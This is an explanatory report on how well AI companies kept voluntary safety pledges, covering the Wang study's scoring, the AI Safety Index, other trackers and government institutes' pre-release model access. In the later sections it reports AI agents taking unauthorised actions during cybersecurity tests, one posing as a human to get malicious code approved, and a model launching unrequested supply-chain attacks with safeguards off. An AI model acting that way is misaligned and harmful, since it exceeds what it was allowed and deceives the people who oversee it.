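The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. They average 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The companies that signed in July 2023 average 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September. These are nearly the same finding, because the July group is the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored 37%, much like the later signatories. Inflection is only one case, but its score suggests that signing early mattered less than the kind of company that signed. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the commitments fitted the July companies' business practices better.

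According to the appendix, members such as Google and Meta also received credit for two information-sharing indicators simply because they belong to the Forum. Those two points out of 30 could account for about 7 of the 33 or 34 percentage points between members and non-members.

Some indicators barely distinguish the companies. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which they would do anyway to sell the models. None got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing non-public information with government, because they had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to their models.

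### A zero does not mean that nothing happened

Undisclosed action and inaction both score zero. If no company gets a point that it doesn't deserve, the score depends on action and disclosure like this:

observed score = share that acted × share of those whose action was disclosed and found

If 68% of companies protected their model weights as promised, but only a quarter of those published enough for a researcher to tell, the observed score would be 0.68 × 0.25 = 17%, the figure in the study. Other combinations of compliance and disclosure rates would give the same score.

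| Share of real follow-through disclosed and found | Real follow-through that would give a 17% score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 17% | 100% |

The scores alone can't show which row is closest to the truth. Some of the zeros for weight security seem to reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of security. IBM and Nvidia both provide clients with services for detecting insider threats, but neither got the point because neither clearly disclosed using such protection for its own models. It would be a little strange if neither used it. On red-teaming, Apple described testing its models manually and automatically, but got zero because its technical report didn't specify which risks the testing covered.

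Security may justify some of this silence, but Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators. Anthropic disclosed that it has an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI described the internal service that controls access to its weights. Other companies could probably publish this much too, since these two did and a thief gains very little from learning that an insider-risk programme exists.

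Public reporting is the exception, because publishing is the promised action. A zero on this measure means that the company didn't publish what the indicator required, unless the search missed a document. The 64% average is therefore the study's closest estimate of the share of promises kept, though some of the missing 36% comes from strict scoring. For example, OpenAI lost the point for limitations because its o1 system card discussed several safety problems but didn't describe the model's limitations comprehensively.

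A company could also object that the pledge never covered the model in question. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, using Phi-4 for Microsoft. But Microsoft signed the July 2023 text, which applies to models beyond the industry-wide frontier, and few people would put Phi-4 in that group. The September wording refers to each company's own best model, so it better supports the choice of Phi-4.

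### How far the numbers depend on the scoring

Model-weight security has the worst score, but it has little effect on the overall average because it supplies only three of the 30 indicators. Companies earned 8 of the 48 available points for it in the preprint's table. Without those indicators, the average is

(251 − 8) / (480 − 48) = 243 / 432 ≈ 56%

instead of 52%. The same sum with the proceedings' figures gives 245 / 432, or 57%, instead of 53%.

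Weighting all indicators equally has a similar effect in the other direction. Public reporting has seven indicators and third-party reporting has two, so public reporting counts for more than three times as much. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the average would fall to 48% and Microsoft would overtake Google. There's no obvious reason to prefer either method. One could just as well argue that protecting model weights matters more than everything else on the list.

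Half of the sixteen companies received all four points for watermarking by default because they don't make models that produce audio or images. Excluding those 32 judgements lowers the preprint's average from 52% to 49%. The eight companies that do make such models still average about 84% on watermarking, which is higher than the result for any other commitment.

The scoring for third-party reporting seems too harsh because it treats two alternatives as separate indicators. One is establishing bounties, contests or prizes for reporting flaws, and the other is adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty. Google and Meta had extended existing programmes and lost a point for not starting new ones. Inflection had started one and lost a point because it had no earlier programme to extend. Eight companies had met at least one indicator, so the average would be 50% instead of 34% if meeting either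 were enough.

Wang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no scoring is "potentially reductive". They chose it because narrow questions leave less room for a scorer's opinion, and they released every score with its justification so that others could combine them differently. This partly addresses the problem, but combining yes-or-no scores differently still can't show how well a company did something.

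They also agree that some commitments suited some companies badly. For example, it makes little sense to take points from a company for not saying how it secures its own model weights if it mostly uses other companies' models. They blame the pledge, which made essentially the same demands of all sixteen companies. But the study could have adjusted its scoring. It gave companies without image or audio models their watermarking points by default, and it could have treated weight security the same way throughout, as its appendix does for Palantir.

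The most serious limit is that the scores have no baseline, so they can't show what the pledge changed. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without it. For example, Meta's two points for helping with society's greatest challenges rest on documents from 2022 about a climate partnership and a course in deep learning. Meta made the pledge in July 2023, so it can't have caused either programme.

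Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments, and each follows from a difficulty they had in scoring:

- The wording should state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it.
- Governments should tailor commitments to each company, or to its role in the AI supply chain. A 2024 set of White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse did some of this by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties.
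- The public should be able to verify the results. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did for each commitment, and in particular what they did differently because of it.

Several companies had already published accounts of their progress, but Wang and colleagues didn't always accept them. Meta claimed to have shared information by publishing documents about its models. The researchers counted those documents as public reporting, and gave points for information sharing only where a company had gone beyond public disclosure. They prefer Anthropic's web page, which lists each of the company's commitments beside the actions meant to fulfil it. This makes the commitments much easier to check, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept them.

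### What journalists found a year after the pledge

Melissa Heikkilä's article for MIT Technology Review was one of two journalistic checks published around the first anniversary in July 2024. She asked the seven original signatories how they had met each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. The Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, adds that it wasn't clear what the commitments had changed. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw "some good practices" in how the companies handled their own products, but thought they were nowhere near good governance.

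Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called adherence "patchy". Its main source was Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch. He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. This roughly matches the 69% score that Wang and colleagues later gave the July 2023 group.

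The journalists could ask about quality, which the study's yes-or-no scoring leaves out. Google, Microsoft and Meta all scored points for bug bounties that cover AI, but Transformer reports that their programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week.

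The two accounts conflict on OpenAI's bug bounty. Transformer reports that the programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models, even though the pledge called for including them. Wang and colleagues give OpenAI the point for expanding its programme to cover model issues, citing the company's 2023 announcement. That announcement predates Transformer's article, so a later change to the programme doesn't obviously explain the conflict. If Transformer is right, OpenAI has a point it didn't earn. The formula above assumes there are no unearned points, and each one would make the scores overstate real follow-through.

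The pledge names self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, as something to test for. Transformer found that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test for it. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence of such testing at either company, and gave both a zero on the indicator for covering the full range of risks, which only OpenAI and Anthropic passed.

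### Changes since the end of 2024

The scores describe the companies as of 31 December 2024 and leave out every model and document released since. Wang and colleagues give the same 52% and 17% in the study's NeurIPS listing, so they did not rescore the companies for it.

Some scores would be different now. In 2024, neither Google nor Microsoft earned the point for sharing information with government. OpenAI and Anthropic earned it for their access agreements, so Google and Microsoft would probably earn it now for their May 2026 agreements with CAISI. Scores could also fall, because many indicators apply to a company's current flagship model, and each new flagship needs its own tests and report.

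## What do safety scorecards measure, and how reliable are their grades?

Safety scorecards cover more of what companies do than Wang and colleagues' study, which scored one pledge at one point in time. Some of their makers also update them regularly, so they could in principle show whether follow-through is improving. The most widely reported is probably the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. The fourth edition came out in July 2026, and its highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+.

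### How the Institute arrives at a grade

The Institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news reports. In April they also sent each company a survey of about 35 questions on matters companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblower protections and financial ties to outside testers. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Many of the indicators are broad topics, such as the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy, and most aren't yes-or-no questions like those in the White House study.

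Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. No formula connects the indicators to the grade, so a reviewer can decide that one indicator matters more than all the others in its domain. The Institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on) and averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain. It then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten.

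Besides the American companies, this edition covers three Chinese developers (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and Mistral, which is French.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
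| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The letter grades in the table match the scores only if the Institute rounds down, which makes the grades slightly harsher than the scores. On the Institute's scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- is worth 2.7, so Anthropic's C+, with a score of 2.66, is almost a B-. Rounding to the nearest letter would give Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, and xAI and DeepSeek a D- instead of a failing grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because its score was 0.02 points too low, and one passage of the full report still gives it a C+.

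In its web summary, the Future of Life Institute writes that "no company exceeds C-" in existential safety, the domain that covers preparation for AI systems that could escape human control. This suggests that at least one company got a C-, but the tables in the full report consistently give Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. The full report contains the same sentence, so this looks like careless wording rather than a second set of grades.

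### What the reviewers found about follow-through

Seven of the nine companies signed the Seoul commitments of 2024. The firmest finding is that five of them have published the safety framework they promised, while Z.ai and Mistral had not done so by June 2026, well over a year after the deadline. The Institute also lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented", but its evidence is Anthropic's own answer to the survey.

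The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause commitments. On whistleblowing, they found that several companies' records were worse than their policies. They rated Meta's policy reasonably well but lowered the company's grade because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The Institute finds that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". But the full report's evidence for this is mostly about politics.

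The reviewers contrasted Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with its parent company, Google. Hassabis has said that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, but Google opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, and trade groups that represent Google opposed later bills in California and Illinois. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The contrast is real, but part of it is between two executives who seem to disagree, and trade groups with many other members did some of the lobbying.

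The case against OpenAI is stronger. Altman asked the US Senate for federal licensing of AI in 2023, but in 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes mandatory pre-release testing and other rules. OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company doesn't directly fund any such group. The reviewers also criticized OpenAI for opposing SB 53, California's transparency act, but the evidence sheet they used lists "no public stance" on that law. The sheet also cites a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to align the state's rules with federal ones, which a reviewer might reasonably read as opposition.

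Musk had publicly supported SB 1047, and in 2026 he told a jury that AI "could kill us all". The evidence on his company is mainly silence, because the Institute found no public position from xAI on the other five laws and proposals it checked.

This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the Institute drew, which is that an executive's warnings are a poor guide to how the company will lobby. The Institute compared endorsements with political positions, so its finding provides little evidence about whether companies carry out the tests or security measures they have committed to. The Institute also calls these leaders' public messages "reassuring", which is a poor description of Musk's and Hassabis's. It leaves Anthropic out of the finding, although its own evidence sheet describes a similar gap there, where Amodei's warnings became sharper while the company weakened its safety framework.

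### Disclosure, policy, action and safety

The Index covers how much a company publishes, how good its policies are, whether it acts on them and how safe its models are. A single letter grade often combines several of these, even though a company can do well on any one without doing well on the others.

Alibaba Cloud, for example, got an F for risk assessment and a C- for current harms. It had published little of substance about testing its models for dangerous capabilities, but its models did better than the reviewers expected on safety benchmarks. Like the zeros in the White House study, the F may reflect only a lack of disclosure.

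Credit for written promises can be misleading too. Four companies have no safety framework, but the Institute says they earned a little credit in that domain for signing relevant commitments. If those include the Seoul commitments, Z.ai and Mistral got credit for promising a safety framework even though not having one lowered their grades.

Disclosure can also expose a company to criticism. Only OpenAI told the Institute how outside testing of its models related to their use inside the company. It said that outsiders finished their tests only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers rightly criticized this, but a company that did the same and kept quiet would have escaped the criticism. OpenAI also acknowledged in the survey that it had no written requirement to report serious incidents to any outside body. Answers like these are a good reason to run a survey, and the Institute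 publishes them in full.

Actual safety is the hardest of the four to measure. The current harms domain uses benchmark results and publicly reported incidents, and the Institute warns that benchmarks should be treated as a floor. The Institute doesn't grade the protection of model weights because companies disclose too little about it. It also can't verify what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business customers, warns that the grades don't certify how a model will behave in use.

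### How other trackers compare

| Tracker | What it scores | Evidence | Who scores | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Practices, policies, disclosure and some outcomes at nine companies | Public documents, news, benchmarks and a survey | Seven outside experts | July 2026, with evidence to 3 June |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure by 13 companies, on 100 indicators | Information from the companies | Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere | December 2025 |
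| SaferAI's ratings | Quality of companies' risk management on paper | Published safety frameworks | SaferAI, a non-profit | July 2026 |
| Seoul table within the AI Safety Index | Whether companies signed, published a framework and put it into practice | Public documents and survey answers | The Institute's staff | July 2026, with evidence to 3 June |
| AI Lab Watch | Companies' work to avert catastrophic risks | Mostly public information | Zach Stein-Perlman | 15 September 2025 |

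AI Lab Watch seems to be dormant, so it is now mainly useful as a historical record. The Institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of the companies' safety research and has added newer papers to it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, built a tracker that covers only the Seoul commitments.

SaferAI's and the Institute's grades aren't fully independent. The Institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also shared its underlying evidence, but separate reviewers did the grading. If a company does well on both, two groups of reviewers have judged much the same documents favorably, and anything missing from SaferAI's evidence could affect both results.

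*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures disclosure and isn't intended to measure safety, so a company could score well by publishing full details of a dangerous model. The index's team has been careful about conflicts of interest. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), one researcher, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. He then left the project, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

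The same company can get quite different results from different trackers. The White House figures below are from Wang and colleagues, and the rest are from the AI Safety Index.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledge, to end of 2024 | 80% | 83% | 67% |
| Seoul framework, to June 2026 | Published and substantially implemented | Published, implementation in progress | Published and substantially implemented |
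| Index grade for safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C- |
| Index overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 1.32 |

OpenAI scored one point out of 30 higher than Anthropic on the White House pledge, but clearly lower in the Index. Their letter grades differ most in governance, where Anthropic has a B and OpenAI a C. That domain covers company structure and whistleblowing, neither of which was among the eight White House commitments. Anthropic also did better on information sharing, partly because it was the only one of the nine companies to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and a detailed account of how the model should behave.

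Meta matches Anthropic in the Seoul table because the table measures whether a company has put its own framework into practice, so a company that promises less can finish sooner. The reviewers gave Meta's framework itself a C-, criticizing it for undisclosed thresholds and for giving the board no power over releases. OpenAI's "in progress" could mean that it is further along than Meta with a more demanding plan, or that it gave a more candid answer.

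### How reliable are the grades?

Wang and colleagues published every score and reported how often their scorers agreed. The Institute publishes averages and some comments, but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This may protect reviewers from pressure, but it hides how much they disagreed. If five reviewers graded a domain, a D+ could mean that all five gave a D+, or that two gave a B, one a D- and two an F. The D+ would deserve much more confidence if all five agreed.

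Some of the comments show that reviewers disagreed. Some found little to evaluate in the lowest-scoring companies' governance, while others noted that no one had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping the grades consistent.

Small differences mean very little under this system. If five people graded a domain and two of them had marked OpenAI one step higher, its overall score would have risen by

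(0.3 + 0.3) / 5 / 6 = 0.02

which is enough for a C+. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is even less informative. The larger gaps are more believable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also well ahead of the other companies in the previous edition, according to the press release from the Future of Life Institute (2025).

A company's rank may depend partly on whether it answered the survey. The five companies that did, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, all rank above the four that didn't. Answering probably raises a company's grades by giving reviewers more to credit, but companies that take safety seriously are probably also more likely to answer. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it submitted no answers, which may explain some of the fall. But the reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including reports that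 people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors.

#### Comparing one edition with the next

The Institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and on military use. Both are in the domain on current harms, so changes in that grade partly reflect the new indicators. The panel also gained a member. The list of companies has grown from six in 2024 to nine. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) lists seven for the summer of 2025. A company's rank can therefore change because the Institute added a competitor.

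The Transparency Index has a bigger version of this problem. Stanford University (2025) reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and cautioned that the criteria had changed. As Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, the researchers added indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Suppose those four newcomers averaged 20 points. The other nine companies would then have averaged

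(13 × 40 − 4 × 20) / 9 ≈ 49

and the newcomers would account for about half of the 18-point fall. Harder indicators could explain much of the rest. The fall in the average is therefore weak evidence that companies had become more secretive.

#### Writing for the test

Companies know what the scorecards reward. The Future of Life Institute's website lists ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". The Institute does this because it wants the Index to create "reputational pressure" on companies to do better.

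The Transparency Index shows how quickly companies can raise their scores. Between October 2023 and May 2024, the eight developers included in both of its first two editions gained 19 points on average, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 and OpenAI gaining one. This is a success for an index of disclosure, which is meant to encourage companies to publish more. But if a company publishes a whistleblowing policy to improve its safety grade, the policy is useful only if the company follows it, and reviewers may not find out for years whether it does.

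#### The Institute's own views

The Index also rewards agreement with the Institute. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered the Institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, backed by the Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A third covers companies' positions on safety laws, and the grading guide reserves an A in that domain for companies that advocate stronger standards. A company that sincerely objects to a particular bill could lose marks for it.

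The survey and the superintelligence statement probably have little effect on the overall score. If reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally, these two would make up a fifth of that domain, or about 3% of the total. That could still change the ranking of companies with close scores. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither and finished 0.01 points behind.

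The choice of reviewers may matter more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share the Institute's serious concerns about advanced AI. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The Institute says it chose the panel for expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. A uniformly strict panel would lower everyone's grades without changing the order much, so this objection weakens the claim that no company deserves better than a C+ more than it weakens the ranking. There's little sign of favouritism towards past supporters, since Musk was an early backer of the Institute and his company got an F.

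#### How the companies and the Institute responded

Companies have said fairly little in public about their grades. After the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). xAI sent what appeared to be an automated reply attacking the media, and neither response addressed a specific grade.

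Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He cited the participation of more than half of them as evidence that they care. Participation has grown since the first edition but has recently levelled off. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that five of eight companies answered for the December 2025 edition. Five of nine answered in 2026.

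Mistral made the most substantial objection. It told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release their model weights openly, because their customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. It also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Mistral has a point about some indicators, such as whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company can hardly prevent this once anyone can download the weights. But it can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral had promised at Seoul to do.

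## Do companies give government safety institutes the access they promised?

A government institute can test a model before release only if the company gives it access. By May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the US government this access. Britain's AISI has no legal right to access models, and in September 2026 the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI.

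### The dispute over Bletchley

Politico reported in April 2024 that three of four leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had not given AISI a model before release. The exception was Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. The AI Safety Newsletter, summarising the story, added that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without giving the institute any time to test it.

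Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Neither reply contradicts Politico's account. Second-hand claims without named sources circulated online that other companies had shared unreleased models but couldn't talk about it.

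AISI's own publications don't settle the matter. *Our fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced the institute's first technical results, which came from models that were already public. This is what we would expect if Politico was right, but AISI might have published the same results even if it had also tested unreleased models in confidence.

Much of the expectation came from Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who announced after the Bletchley meeting that companies and governments would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The agreed text contains no promise to give an institute a model. It also gives each government a role in testing models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". Under that wording, Britain had a better claim to test Google DeepMind's models than Meta's, and Clegg's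 position was defensible.

The companies deserve some criticism even without a written promise, because a company that had never agreed to what Sunak described could have corrected him at the time.

### What the later agreements require

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic made more explicit agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* found the institute's main work largely unchanged. It still tested models for dangerous capabilities, such as those related to hacking and biological weapons.

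| Date | Parties | What the company agreed to | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic with the US institute | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research | Official summaries |
| February and July 2025 | Anthropic, then OpenAI, with the British government | General cooperation, with no list of models to test | The text, which is not legally binding |
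| 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI with CAISI | Testing before and after release; joint research | An official summary |
| In force by October 2026 | Major developers with AISI | Voluntary access before release | Press reports and ministers' statements |

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* summarizes the May 2026 agreements but leaves the companies' duties unclear. NIST says the agreements "enable" the government to evaluate models before public release, and that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This wording does not require a company to submit every model or to remove the safeguards from any of them. NIST gave no minimum testing period and did not claim that CAISI could delay a release.

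Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part. That count leaves out Meta, which NIST did not name.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House's voluntary framework of August 2026 covers tests of advanced models' hacking abilities. The document was still unpublished five weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A company could therefore promise to follow the framework and fully keep that promise without outsiders being able to know what it had done.

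### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a company can test a model and still be late to report on it publicly. Google released the model as "experimental" on 25 March 2025. It then said that it had tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a fuller report towards the end of that month.

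That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and to how little Google had disclosed about outside testing. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

The complaint about timing is fair, but Google's 2023 promise to the White House to publish reports on significant new releases supports it better than the Seoul text, which sets no deadline for a report on each model. Google's defence depends on an experimental model not counting as a release, which is a weak argument once the public can use the model.

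Google was quicker with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It published the model card at launch and said it had given AISI early access. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that AISI was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Google had announced Argon on 30 September with restricted access, so Narayan's statement doesn't show whether the tests began before the first customers had the model.

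### The American request to bypass Britain

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved partners without giving AISI access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. If Politico's account of Claude 3 is right, it was at least the second time. Anthropic had given access to comparable American organisations, and British officials worried about a wider "protectionist shift" among US companies.

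An explanation emerged later that month, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted time to secure US systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

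*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. "Declined" suggests the company chose this itself, but the government's request is a likely reason. Anthropic doesn't seem to have confirmed that, and said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to "a set of U.S. organizations". After the export controls of June, the company had good reason to take a request seriously.

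AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. If the American policy covered every frontier model, either US officials had finished with Astra before AISI tested it or OpenAI had not waited for them.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had then dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the report, but Reuters had not yet received a reply from the administration or either company. Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

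Companies could be blamed for not giving AISI access in 2024, but in 2026 a company that wanted to cooperate could have been obstructed by its own government. A British law might not have solved this, since most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) nevertheless lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in British policy. The House of Commons committee warned in November that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release".

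### What the institutes have tested

The public record of institute testing is incomplete. A dash in the table below marks a detail missing from the official statements and news reports about a test. The companies' system cards may include some of these details.

| Model | Institute testing | Before release? | Access | Findings published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | AISI, according to Google | — | — | — |
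| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Early access, then tests of the released product | — | OpenAI described the main findings |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | AISI, according to Google | Yes | — | — |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI | Yes | — | — |
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5; OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | — | Versions not open to the public | Yes, in August 2026 |
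| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | None by AISI before release | No | American organisations only | — |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | Yes | OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off | Yes, in September 2026 |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | AISI, under way in October | — | — | — |
| xAI: no model named | CAISI agreement since May 2026 | The agreement allows it | — | — |
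| Meta: no model named | Not among the companies in NIST's May 2026 announcement | — | — | — |

IT Pro wrote that AISI received Mythos 5 in April, but the model Anthropic introduced that month was Mythos Preview, so the entry uses that name.

The records for OpenAI and Anthropic are the fullest, and they include the clearest case of a model that AISI didn't get access to. xAI's row is nearly empty because NIST named the companies in its agreements but not the models it had tested. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and any of these companies' models could be among them.

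### How to tell whether access is real

When a company says the government tested its model, the testers could have had anything from a month with a version that lacked safeguards to an afternoon with the finished product. Four details help distinguish these cases.

The first thing to check is how many days before public release the institute received the model, because testers need time to find problems and the company needs time to fix them. When IT Pro asked about Mythos 5.1, a British government spokesperson said that AISI had tested Astra "before public release", which doesn't specify how many days before. Public release may also be the wrong date to use, because, as OpenAI's survey answer about internal use showed, a test can finish before then and still come after staff across the company have started using the model.

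Which version testers get matters just as much. If a model refuses to help with an attack, testers can't tell whether it could have helped until someone removes the safeguards. They also need the protected version, to find out how easily an attacker could get round those safeguards. AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, in 29.2% of simulated runs the model carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of the public version alone could have missed this.

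Such access carries risks. AISI disclosed in August 2026 that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests, some directed at real people and organisations. The Indian Express reported that one agent invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval for malicious code. Narayan said that the actions failed and that the institute quickly stopped them. Companies therefore have reason to worry about handing over an unprotected model, and an institute that wants one has to show that it can contain the model.

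An institute's freedom to publish is harder to judge, because outsiders rarely know what it has left out. In January 2026 Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had evaluated 22 anonymised models but published detailed evaluations of only two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anonymous results can show that the industry's safeguards are weak, but customers can't use them to avoid the weakest product. By August AISI was naming the models whose agents had misbehaved, which is better evidence of independence than another favourable joint announcement.

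An institute also has to be free to contradict its own government. The American institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. In October the administration was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited a report in The Information. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A month later PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Even if a company gives CAISSI everything it asks for, the public might hear only the findings that suit the administration.

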